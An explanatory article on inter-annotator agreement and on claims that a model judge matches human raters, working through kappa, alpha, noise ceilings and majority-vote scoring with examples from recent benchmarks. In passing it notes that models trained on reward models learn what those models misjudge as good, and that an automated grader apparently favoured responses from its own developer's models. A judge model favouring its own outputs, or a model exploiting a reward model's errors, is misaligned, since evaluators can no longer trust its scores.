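# Inter-annotator agreement and the claim that a model judges as well as people

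## What the claim says and how agreement is measured

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same items give them the same labels. Researchers in psychology, medicine and content analysis have used it for decades to check that human judgments are consistent enough to rely on. Developers of language models also compare it with how often a model agrees with the human raters. When the two figures are close, they often conclude that the model judges about as well as a person.

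The simplest case is a comparison of two answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Two language models each write an answer, and a person who does not know which model wrote which reads both and picks the better one. That person is a rater (many papers say annotator), the pair of answers is the item, and the choice is the label. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers pass many such comparisons to a judge model. Often the judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that contains the question, both answers and some instructions for choosing between them. It can also be a reward model, which developers train on a large collection of human choices between pairs of answers. A reward model gives every answer a number r, and in the usual formulation the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference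 between the two numbers:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the rice answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the model predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Developers then use reward models to train other models, so the next model learns to do what the reward model systematically misjudges as good.

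The argument from agreement to quality has three lines:

1. Human raters agree with each other at rate A.
2. The model agrees with human raters at rate A, or close to it.
3. So the model judges at human level.

The argument draws a conclusion about the quality of judgment from measurements of how often pairs of labels match, without checking any label against a correct answer. It is appealing because a model seems to do a rater's job if nobody could pick it out of a panel of raters by looking at who agrees with whom. Some researchers also treat A, the agreement between human raters, as a noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach against noisy human labels.

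### The argument in current use

A recent example is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage emotional dependence. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether each reply violates a given rule. To check the judge, the researchers recruited six raters, who worked in three pairs. Each pair labelled a different set of 30 replies, so 90 replies received two human labels each. The raters agreed with each other on 88.9% of replies, and the judge agreed with the raters in 86.7% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, was 0.76 between the raters and 0.71 between the judge and the raters. The researchers concluded that the judge was "approximately as consistent with human annotators as human annotators are with each other".

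A gap of 2.2 percentage points on 90 items is too small to show that the judge agrees with people less often than they agree with each other. The published percentages imply that the raters agreed on 80 items and split on 10. Because the label is a yes or a no, the judge matched exactly one rater on each split item. To reach its total of 156 matches in 180 comparisons, it must have matched both raters on 73 of the other 80 items and contradicted both on 7. Each of those 7 items adds one point to the humans' lead and each of the 10 split items subtracts half a point, which leaves a net 2 points over 90 items. The standard error of the gap is about 3.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −4.5 to +9. The judge may therefore agree with people somewhat more often than they agree with each other, or nine percentage points less often. This interval doesn't account for the choice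 of raters. Agreement within the three pairs ranged from 83.3% to 96.7%, so six different raters could have moved the human figure by more than the gap. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that the two rates match, which statisticians test for separately.

A later revision of the paper adds a second study of 180 new items, 20 for each of nine rules. The raters agreed with each other on 86.7% of items, and the judge agreed with them in 82.2% of comparisons. The same calculation gives a gap of 4.4 points, with an interval from about −1 to +10. The results for each rule are more informative than the total. On unsolicited flattery, the raters agreed with each other 90% of the time and the judge agreed with them 70% of the time. On emotional expression, the judge agreed with the raters more often (92.5%) than they agreed with each other (85%). Twenty items per rule are too few to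 prove much on their own, and the worst of nine results may look bad by chance. However, two judge models from other companies also fell well short on flattery, at 65% each, and Huang and colleagues conclude that flattery is the hardest of their rules to automate.

OpenAI has published a comparison of the same kind for a harder task. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. The grader's agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, and the professionals' agreement with each other was 70.8%, so the paper describes the grader as only 5% below human agreement.

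These percentages are averages of a score that allows partial agreement. A grader's score, H or A, is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement on one comparison is 1 − |H − A|. A tie against a clear preference therefore earns half credit. A grader that chose between 0 and 1 by coin toss would average 50% whatever the experts thought. The experts are 20.8 points above that level and the automated grader is 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as far. That is a respectable result, but "only 5% below" gives a different impression. OpenAI does not go as far as the third line of the argument. It still recommends expert grading and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute. It also reports that the grader tracked the experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models, and connects this with earlier evidence that models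 favour their own responses.

Other papers use looser versions of the comparison. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, checked three grading tasks against the majority labels of five domain experts, using 135 items per task. They report kappas of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, each within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. This is a lenient standard because the pair of experts who agreed least sets the lower end of the range.

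*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots respond when users contradict them. On a four-way label for what the chatbot did with its original claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans. The paper infers from these similar figures that the distinction is hard to code, rather than that the judge is weak. Yet when both human coders chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%. The kappas come from samples of different sizes, so they are not strictly comparable, but the judge has a problem that the similar kappas don't show, since it missed more than half of the items on which two people agreed.

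Agreement between a model and people can even exceed agreement among the people themselves. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports a check in which GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. The model gave exactly the same rating as one student on 80% of responses and the other on 62%, while the students matched each other on only 56%. These figures could mean that the model judges better than people, but they are just as compatible with the model and one student happening to lean the same way.

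### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, or percentage agreement, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, and most papers report it. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that it can overstate reliability, because two people who label at random will also match some of the time, and more often when one label dominates.

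Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write pₒ for the raw agreement and pₑ for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall mix of labels but spread them over the items at random. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ

and p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the shares of items to which the first and the second rater give label k. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

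The correction depends heavily on how common each label is. For example, two data sets might each have 100 questions like the one about rice, with answers from an old model and a new one. In both data sets, two raters agree on 90 of the 100 pairs. In the first, the models are about equally good, and each rater prefers the new model's answer on 50 pairs. In the second, the new model is much better, and each rater prefers its answer on 90 pairs.

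| | Labels equally common | One label on 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters prefer the new model | 45 | 85 |
| Both raters prefer the old model | 45 | 5 |
| Raters split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The lower kappa reflects real disagreement on the cases that take some discernment. In the lopsided data set, the first rater prefers the old model on 10 pairs, and the second rater agrees on only 5 of them.

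Lopsided labels can make a useless judge appear to reach human level. In the lopsided data set, a judge that always prefers the new model and never reads the answers would match each rater on 90 pairs out of 100, the same rate at which the raters match each other. By raw agreement it has reached human level, but its kappa with either rater is 0 because its chance agreement is also 90%. An argument from agreement should therefore at least compare chance-corrected figures, and on the same items, since kappa also changes when only the mix of labels changes. The first *EUDAIMONIA* check holds up reasonably well on chance agreement, since its percentages and kappas imply a figure of about 54%, close to what balanced labels would give.

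Real data can be far more lopsided than the invented example. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators judged whether models' analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases contained the required steps of reasoning. Their exact agreement was 97%, but their kappa was 0.14 (in Fleiss' version, which handles three or more raters). These figures mean that the rarer label made up only one or two answers in a hundred. The paper calls the low kappa an artifact of prevalence, and it is right that the annotators were not labelling carelessly. But with almost no negative cases, the data set offers almost no evidence that the annotators can recognise one, and a judge that always answered yes would score close to 97% or better against each of them. James describes an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when labels are this uneven, but it cannot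 make up for the missing negative cases.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole data set regardless of item. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores on a scale, it can be the squared difference, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which checks a model judge against two human experts, uses alpha instead of kappa partly because alpha extends beyond two raters. For two raters with unordered labels and nothing missing, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical, because alpha pools the raters' label frequencies and kappa keeps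 them separate. James treats the two measures as equivalent in this case.

Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not use kappa or alpha to assess OpenAI's grader because their graders give ordered scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. This is not a strong reason, since alpha is a standard measure for ordered scores and kappa has a weighted form for them. A chance-corrected figure would have helped because OpenAI found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the experts seldom preferred, so one label dominates those comparisons.

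Correlation is the usual choice when raters give scores. For scores xᵢ and yᵢ on the same items, with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks. Both measure whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, and ignore a constant offset. If one rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, raw agreement is 0, and alpha with squared distances is about 0.71. The offset doesn't affect how the answers are ranked, but it changes which ones clear a threshold of 4.

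Published comparisons sometimes mix averaged scores with individual ones, as well as mixing measures of agreement. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that the average score of three judge models correlates at 0.78 with the average score of three humans. It calls this at least as high as agreement among the humans, but that figure, about 0.71, is the correlation between pairs of individuals. Averaging three people's scores cancels part of each person's noise, so an average tends to correlate more strongly with other scores than one person's scores do. A like-for-like comparison would compare the 0.78 with the correlation between the average scores of the three humans and those of a second panel of three humans.

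Whichever measure they use, papers often describe the result with labels from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Researchers have never agreed on the thresholds, as James notes, and the labels add no information to the number.

### Reliability and validity

All four measures assess reliability, meaning the consistency of the labels. They do not assess validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, one answer to the rice question might give a safe limit of four days in a single plain sentence, while the other gives two weeks, with friendly explanations and tidy headings. If the raters are supposed to choose the more accurate answer and both choose the two-week one, they agree completely and are both wrong. A judge model that also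 favors tidy headings will choose the same answer and agree with them completely.

Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability doesn't guarantee it. When a label is yes or no and a correct answer exists, exactly one of two raters who disagree must be wrong. The 10 items on which raters disagreed in the first *EUDAIMONIA* study would therefore imply at least 10 mistakes among the 180 human labels, or 5.6%. The total could be higher, because both raters could be wrong on any of the 80 items where they agreed.

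To find those mistakes, researchers need a source of correct answers other than the raters. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) uses data with known answers for the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.90 with each other, and the paper separately checked their labels against the known answers. Three judge models correlated strongly with the annotators' consensus overall (ρ between 0.86 and 0.92). But when the prompt showed the judge the label, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.41 on true matches, while it stayed between 0.78 and 0.87 on non-matches. Part of the drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to shrink within a single class, where scores vary less. However, the non-matches are also a single class, and the correlation remained high there.

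The choice of what to label can also undermine validity. The *EUDAIMONIA* raters decided whether a reply broke a rule, and Huang and colleagues state that a violation marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not demonstrated harm. Raters and judge could agree on every instance of flattery without showing whether that kind of flattery hurts users. Validity is usually even harder to establish when raters compare two answers, because "better" seldom has an answer key and the raters' own choices are the only evidence of which choice was right.

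## Why agreement between two people is not the limit for a model

When two people judge the same item, a mistake by either one will usually make them disagree. A judge that is always right disagrees with a person only when the person is wrong, so it should agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

### The ceiling for labels

Suppose that raters choose the more accurate of two answers to the rice question and to many questions like it. In each pair, one answer really is more accurate. Every rater chooses it with probability p, and a mistake by one rater makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², since there is only one wrong choice. Their rate of agreement is

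A = p² + (1 − p)²

A perfect judge agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, so its rate of agreement is p. This exceeds A by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is positive as long as the raters are right more than half the time but not always.

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between two raters | Agreement between a rater and a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
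| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |

The noise ceiling is therefore p rather than A, but p can be calculated from A: p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. In the first *EUDAIMONIA* check by Huang and colleagues, raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, which gives p = 94.1%. If the assumptions hold, a perfect judge would have agreed with those raters about five percentage points more often than they agreed with each other.

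A model could beat even this ceiling if the raters' mistakes were predictable from the items. If raters often overrated items with tidy headings, a model with the same bias would match some mistaken labels that a perfect judge would not.

### When equal agreement means equal accuracy

The same assumptions give the argument from agreement its strongest case. Let a judge model be right with probability q, and let its mistakes be independent of the raters' mistakes. It agrees with a rater when both are right or both are wrong, so its rate of agreement is

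M = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Subtracting the human rate gives

M − A = (q − p)(2p − 1)

If raters do better than a coin toss, 2p − 1 is positive, so M equals A exactly when q equals p, and M is greater than A exactly when q is greater than p. In this setting, a judge that matches human agreement is as accurate as the average rater, and one that exceeds it is more accurate, so we can compare their accuracy without an answer key.

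The factor 2p − 1 also determines how much a difference in accuracy changes agreement. If raters are right 90% of the time, a judge that is five points more accurate than they are will agree with a rater four points more often than another rater would. If raters are right 60% of the time, the same advantage adds one point, and developers would need thousands of comparisons to detect it.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's 86.7% agreement with the raters converts to an accuracy of 91.6%, against their 94.1%, a gap within the statistical uncertainty.

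The proof's most basic assumption is that each item has a correct answer, since p and q are undefined without one. It also assumes that raters are right more often than wrong. Agreement figures cannot confirm this, because two raters who are each wrong on 90% of items agree 82% of the time, the same rate as two who are each right on 90%. Finally, the proof assumes that mistakes are independent, both among the raters and between the raters and the judge, so it does not apply to a judge that shares the raters' bias toward tidy headings.

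Finally, mistakes must be spread evenly over items and raters. Suppose raters always get the easy half of the items right and get 80% of the hard half right. One judge gets every easy item right and 85% of the hard ones. Another gets 90% of the easy items right and every hard one. The second judge is more accurate overall, at 95% against 92.5%, but it agrees with the raters slightly less often, at 85% against 85.5%. Its mistakes on easy items always contradict the raters, while some of the first judge's mistakes on hard items match theirs. Differences in accuracy between raters also matter. If one rater is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they agree on 72.5% of items. A judge needs to be right only 82% of the time to agree with them that often on average, although the raters average 85%.

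Developers might hope to test these assumptions by adding a third rater. With two labels this doesn't work. Among any three yes-or-no labels, either all three match or exactly one pair does, so the pairwise rates already determine how often all three agree. With more labels there is something to test. In *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, 203 travel specialists compared 1,468 pairs of plans. Three specialists saw each pair and chose the first plan, the second or neither. For K labels, if raters who err are equally likely to choose any wrong label, the formula becomes

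A = p² + (1 − p)² / (K − 1)

The specialists' pairwise agreement was 71.7%, which gives an accuracy of 83.9%. The formula predicts that all three would agree on about 59% of pairs, and they agreed on 59.0%. If they had always agreed on easy pairs and guessed at random on the rest, the figure would have been about 62%, so the match is some evidence for the formula. However, specialists who shared a misconception could also have produced this match.

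The benchmark's automated scorer agreed with the specialists 60.3% of the time, which the paper converts to an accuracy of 68.9%. This conversion is less reliable because the scorer's results seldom tie, so it rarely chooses "neither" and its mistakes are not evenly spread over the labels. Still, even the top of the paper's 95% interval for agreement, 66.7%, converts to an accuracy of only 77%. On these assumptions, the scorer is clearly less accurate than a specialist.

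### The ceiling for scores

Numerical scores need a slightly different model, which usually assumes that a rater's score is the sum of an underlying value for the item and random noise. The noise is assumed to be independent between raters and equally large for all of them. The underlying value is the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, which may not be the correct score.

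If two raters' scores correlate at r, then a share r of the variance in each rater's scores comes from the underlying values and a share 1 − r comes from noise. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the first part alone and reduces the noise to (1 − r)/k. A perfect model gives the underlying values exactly, so its correlation with the average is

√[r / (r + (1 − r)/k)] = √[kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

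If two raters correlate at r, a perfect model correlates with a single rater at √r. When r = 0.5, that model reaches a correlation of 0.71 with one rater and 0.91 with the average of five. A sixth rater would reach only 0.65 with the same average, because their own ratings contain noise. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calls a model human-level if it correlates with the average rating as well as a typical rater correlates with the average of the others, and it calculates a separate, higher ceiling for a model without noise.

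A weak model can look superhuman if its correlation with average ratings is compared with the correlation between two individual raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how safe streets look to people. Individual ratings were noisy, with a reliability (r in the formula) of only 0.138. The model's correlation with the average rating of each image was 0.262, nearly twice as high, but a perfect model would have reached 0.737, so this one achieved a little over a third of what was possible. Against individual ratings, its correlation was 0.125, which makes it almost as good as one rater. That is a low standard here, because one rater's scores correlate at only about 0.37 with the underlying values.

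In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), people and models rate scientific figures. Two human raters were within one point of each other in 71.5% of cases, while the automated rater was within one point of the average human rating in 93.4%. The paper says that this agreement with the average rating cannot be read as superhuman performance at checking captions.

The formula also estimates the comparison missing from the *M-GATE* benchmark. If individual humans correlate with each other at 0.71, a second panel of three should correlate with the first at about 0.88, and a perfect model should correlate with it at about 0.94. The judge models' correlation of 0.78 is probably well below what a second human panel would reach.

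The opposite mistake is to set the ceiling too low. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) splits the people who rated a set of images into two halves, correlates the halves' average ratings, and treats the result as the limit for any model. A perfect model could exceed that limit because its predictions wouldn't have the noise that each half's averages have. If the halves correlate at R, a perfect model should reach √[2R / (1 + R)] against the average of everyone. This makes little difference for most emotions, since an R of 0.93 gives a ceiling of 0.98. For arousal (how intense the feeling is), R was 0.69 in one dataset, so the ceiling rises to 0.90. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the model predicts arousal poorly, because the model falls further below the corrected ceiling.

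In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), the judge model exceeds what the paper calls a human ceiling. Four annotators scored 168 generated images, with an average weighted kappa of 0.531 between pairs. The judge's kappa with each annotator ranged from 0.532 to 0.581. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurements more reliable. That is reasonable if the judge and the annotators do not share mistakes. But the researchers chose the images to cover the judge's whole range of scores, which probably raises its figures more than the annotators'. The judge is also far from any real ceiling. Its correlation with the annotators' average was 0.698, while a perfect model would reach about 0.90 if 0.531 is roughly the correlation between individuals.

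### How the belief spread

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the origin of the belief that human agreement limits what a model can score. They ran one literature search themselves and commissioned another from a professional search service. Both searches looked for papers that state the belief explicitly and for the sources those papers cite. They found such statements easily, some by prominent researchers, but none came with a source.

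The six statements they quote do not all make the same claim. Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim treated it as an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". The first claim is close to true, because noisy labels limit how well anyone can measure a model. The second does not follow from it, because a classifier can be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

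The search service also looked for counterexamples and found, among about 100 candidate papers, six that reported 20 systems with scores above human agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and spotting misplaced stress in spoken German. The median score of these systems was 0.84, and the median human agreement was 0.75.

One sound counterexample disproves an upper bound, but not all 20 compare like with like. Most compare a system's F1 score (which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds) with a measure of human agreement such as kappa. The two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. In one of the six papers, the systems were scored against labels that an adjudicator had settled after two annotators disagreed, and such labels are less noisy than one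 person's. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results were not random noise because human agreement and system performance correlated at 0.81 across the 20 systems. This argument is weak because selecting only systems that score above human agreement makes the two figures rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The belief that human agreement is the limit caused practical problems. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes how Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings of word similarity, partly because models had reached human agreement on older collections. If human agreement was not the limit, researchers could have kept using the older collections. Richie and colleagues also found the belief in university lectures, in slides by a standard textbook's authors and in papers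 published after 2017.

The idea that human agreement limits a model still appears in current work. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) states that human annotations set a "clear upper bound on achievable performance". It reports this bound as an agreement of 1.0, which the combined human ranking reaches by construction. James calls the idea a long-held assumption that judge models now challenge. A recent counterexample is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which used models to record how research papers describe their annotators. The best model agreed with people on 79.9% of labels, and people agreed with each other on 79.2%. The margin is tiny, though, and in a more directly comparable check the model had lower raw agreement than people (74.8%) but a slightly higher alpha (0.602 against 0.585).

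### Models that outperform the people they learned from

The derivation of the noise ceiling assumes a perfect judge. Richie and colleagues used simulations to test whether a model that learns only from noisy human labels can judge almost perfectly. In their first simulation, each item is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Two simulated annotators each label the item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), so they are consistent on extreme items and close to guessing when x is near 0. Each annotator labels a different half of 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns from the training labels and predicts the more likely label for each test item.

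Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. The best possible predictor would reach a kappa of about 0.36, so the model came close to the noise ceiling even though every label it learned from was noisy. This was possible because the noise differs from item to item and mostly cancels out over 1,000 items, leaving the pattern the annotators share. Self-agreement is not an upper bound either, because both annotators follow the same rule and the simulation therefore also describes one person who labels the test items twice.

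Richie and colleagues also ran simulations under conditions less favorable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistent they were, and let them use a second piece of information that the model lacked. They also tested versions of the model that chose labels at random according to its predicted probabilities. The model exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, including one they consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, a small difference in thresholds and a slightly incomplete model. When the model always predicted the more likely label, it fell short in only one of 27 combinations, where the annotators were consistent, had identical thresholds and relied most heavily on the information the model lacked.

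These counts do not indicate how often real models exceed human agreement, because the researchers chose the settings partly to produce both outcomes. The information the model lacked was also never more than half as important as the information it had. Some of the model's wins do not reflect better judgment. When the annotators' thresholds differed, the model learned one in between, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Its lead grew as their thresholds moved apart, but a compromise between two people need not be more correct than either of them.

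Psychologists had found the same effect in real experts decades earlier. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test, the MMPI. Each psychologist rated 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted their ratings from the 11 test scores. The equation never used the diagnoses, so it could reflect only how that psychologist weighed the scores.

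On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the equations' predictions at 0.31. The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 79% of comparisons.

His explanation was that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted and judge the same evidence differently on different days, while the equation applies the same weights every time. But the equation also loses any insight that a weighted sum cannot express. With his average figures, Goldberg's formula gives a gain of about 0.07 from discarding what the equation could not predict and a loss of about 0.05 from discarding valid insight. The net gain was small but common. Kaufmann (2016) reports a meta-analysis in which models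 of this kind beat the human judges in 42 of 52 tasks.

Averaging people's ratings also reduces inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. The equation had little to improve because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. All these figures are well below the 0.46 achieved by an equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves. An equation that copies an expert's weights keeps any errors in them, even if it applies them more consistently than the expert does.

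### Estimating the ceiling from data

The formula for scores assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters disagree equally about all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. The method starts with the variance of the average ratings across items and subtracts the part that comes from noise, which it estimates from the spread of the individual ratings for each item:

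ρ-Perfect = √[(variance of average ratings − noise variance) / variance of average ratings]

Suppose that five people rate each of many speech recordings. The average ratings have a variance of 0.6 across recordings, and individual ratings of the same recording have a variance of 1.0. Averaging five ratings reduces the noise variance to 1.0 / 5 = 0.2. The other 0.4 of the variance in the averages comes from real differences between recordings, so a perfect model's scores would have a correlation of √(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.82 with the average ratings.

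The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate panels of raters. Cumlin tested this on four datasets of speech, film and music ratings by splitting the raters into two halves. For three datasets, the prediction from one half was within 0.01 of the actual correlation. For the fourth, the prediction was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30. The test cannot detect a bias that raters share, because the bias would appear in both halves. Cumlin also reports that the remaining covariance between the halves for a given item was below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset. Real ratings are very unlikely to produce a figure that small, so it is probably zero by construction and not evidence that raters err independently.

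The method is most useful for finding out why a model scores badly. A model that predicts speech quality correlated at 0.87 with human ratings on 2,500 recordings, where the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.39. The ceiling there was also lower, at 0.70, so noisy ratings explain part of the drop, but the model still had much room to improve.

The limit is harder to estimate when the labels are categories. If 70% of people would label a comment as annoyed and 30% as angry, the best prediction is "annoyed", and it will be wrong for 30% of raters. Averaging this minimum error over all items and subtracting it from 100% gives the highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen rater. But most datasets have only a few labels per item. With three labels for this comment, all three will match 37% of the time, and the item will seem to have no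 unavoidable error. The unavoidable error estimated from three labels averages 21% instead of 30%.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examines how much the choice of correction matters. One tool is Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that links unavoidable error to entropy, a measure of how widely the labels for an item spread:

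H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

H is the entropy of the labels, e is the probability of error, K is the number of possible labels and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The inequality sets a lower bound on any predictor's error. With two labels, the bound equals the exact minimum error, which is 30% for the comment above. With more labels, it can be lower than the exact minimum. If there were seven possible emotions, the same 70–30 split would give a bound of only about 13%, though the minimum would still be 30%. Inoshita therefore uses the exact minimum error as the main ceiling and reports Fano's bound alongside it.

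Both require the true distribution of labels, which has to be estimated. On GoEmotions, a dataset of comments with about 3.4 annotators each, the simplest estimate for seven emotion categories puts the unavoidable error at 25.8%. A method that corrects for the small number of labels puts it at 39.1%. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error of 38.8%, which leaves plenty of room to improve under the first estimate but is already below the supposed minimum under the second. Across all the methods, the unavoidable share of its error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible if the estimate is right, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the unavoidable error was overestimated or test data leaked, not as superhuman performance.

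Inoshita's only firm claim about this classifier is that at least about a third of its error is unavoidable. Even the lowest estimates, which come from a model in which some disagreement comes from careless labelling, do not fall below that. The figure is specific to these annotators, their instructions and the text they saw. A model with more context than the annotators had, such as the rest of the conversation, could in principle do better.

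## How scoring against a majority vote changes the comparison

Researchers often combine several raters' labels into one majority label per item, then count how often a model matches it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which proposes an alternative for subjective tasks, calls the majority vote the most common baseline.

An item's majority label is the one chosen by the most raters, who each label the item without seeing the others' choices. Ties need a rule, such as tossing a coin, dropping the item or asking another rater. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses votes from eleven language models instead of people, breaks ties in alphabetical order. This is simple, but it favours labels that come early in the alphabet.

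The model's score is the share of items on which it gives the majority label. Researchers can score a person the same way, but the result depends on whether that person was one of the voters.

### Panel members and outsiders

Suppose that three raters choose the more accurate of two answers to many questions like the one about rice. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

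0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

For a fourth rater with the same accuracy, the previous section's formula for independent mistakes gives an agreement with this majority of

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

A panel member differs from the majority only if the other two raters agree with each other but not with that member, which has probability 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.16. The member therefore scores 84%. This is ten points more than an equally accurate outsider scores, because the member's own vote helps decide the majority. Even three people who label by tossing coins will each match their own majority 75% of the time, while an outsider who tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time.

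Suppose a judge model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are also independent. It matches the majority on 0.9 × 0.896 + 0.1 × 0.104 = 81.7% of items. A developer who compares this with the panel members' 84% will conclude that the model is slightly worse than a person, although it makes half as many mistakes. The model would need an accuracy of about 93% to score the same as panel members who are right 80% of the time.

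| Panel size | Accuracy of the majority | Score of a panel member | Score of an outside rater | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.4% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

With five raters, each vote has less influence on the majority, and the model scores higher than the panel members. The model and the people are the same in every row, so the result of a comparison with panel members can change just because the researchers hired two more raters.

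Majority labels can also make a model look too good, just as average ratings can. In this example, two individual raters agree with each other 68% of the time. A model that is right only 73% of the time agrees with the majority label equally often, so comparing the two agreement rates would make it seem as accurate as raters who are right 80% of the time. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, warn against this comparison and insist that researchers score people and models against the same panel.

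*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared yes-or-no labels from thirteen language models and its three authors, all doctoral students, on texts from 14 political science studies. Scoring the models against the students' majority label instead of against each student raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average, although their labels were the same. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their alpha with each other was 0.61, so a rise of 0.08 would be enough for a model at 0.53 to appear to match them. The paper's main comparison avoids this mistake by scoring both people and models against individuals.

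### Leave-one-out scoring

Leave-one-out scoring removes the advantage that panel members get when their own votes count towards the majority label. Researchers set one rater aside, build the majority label from the others' votes, and check whether that rater and the model each match it. They repeat this for every rater and average the results.

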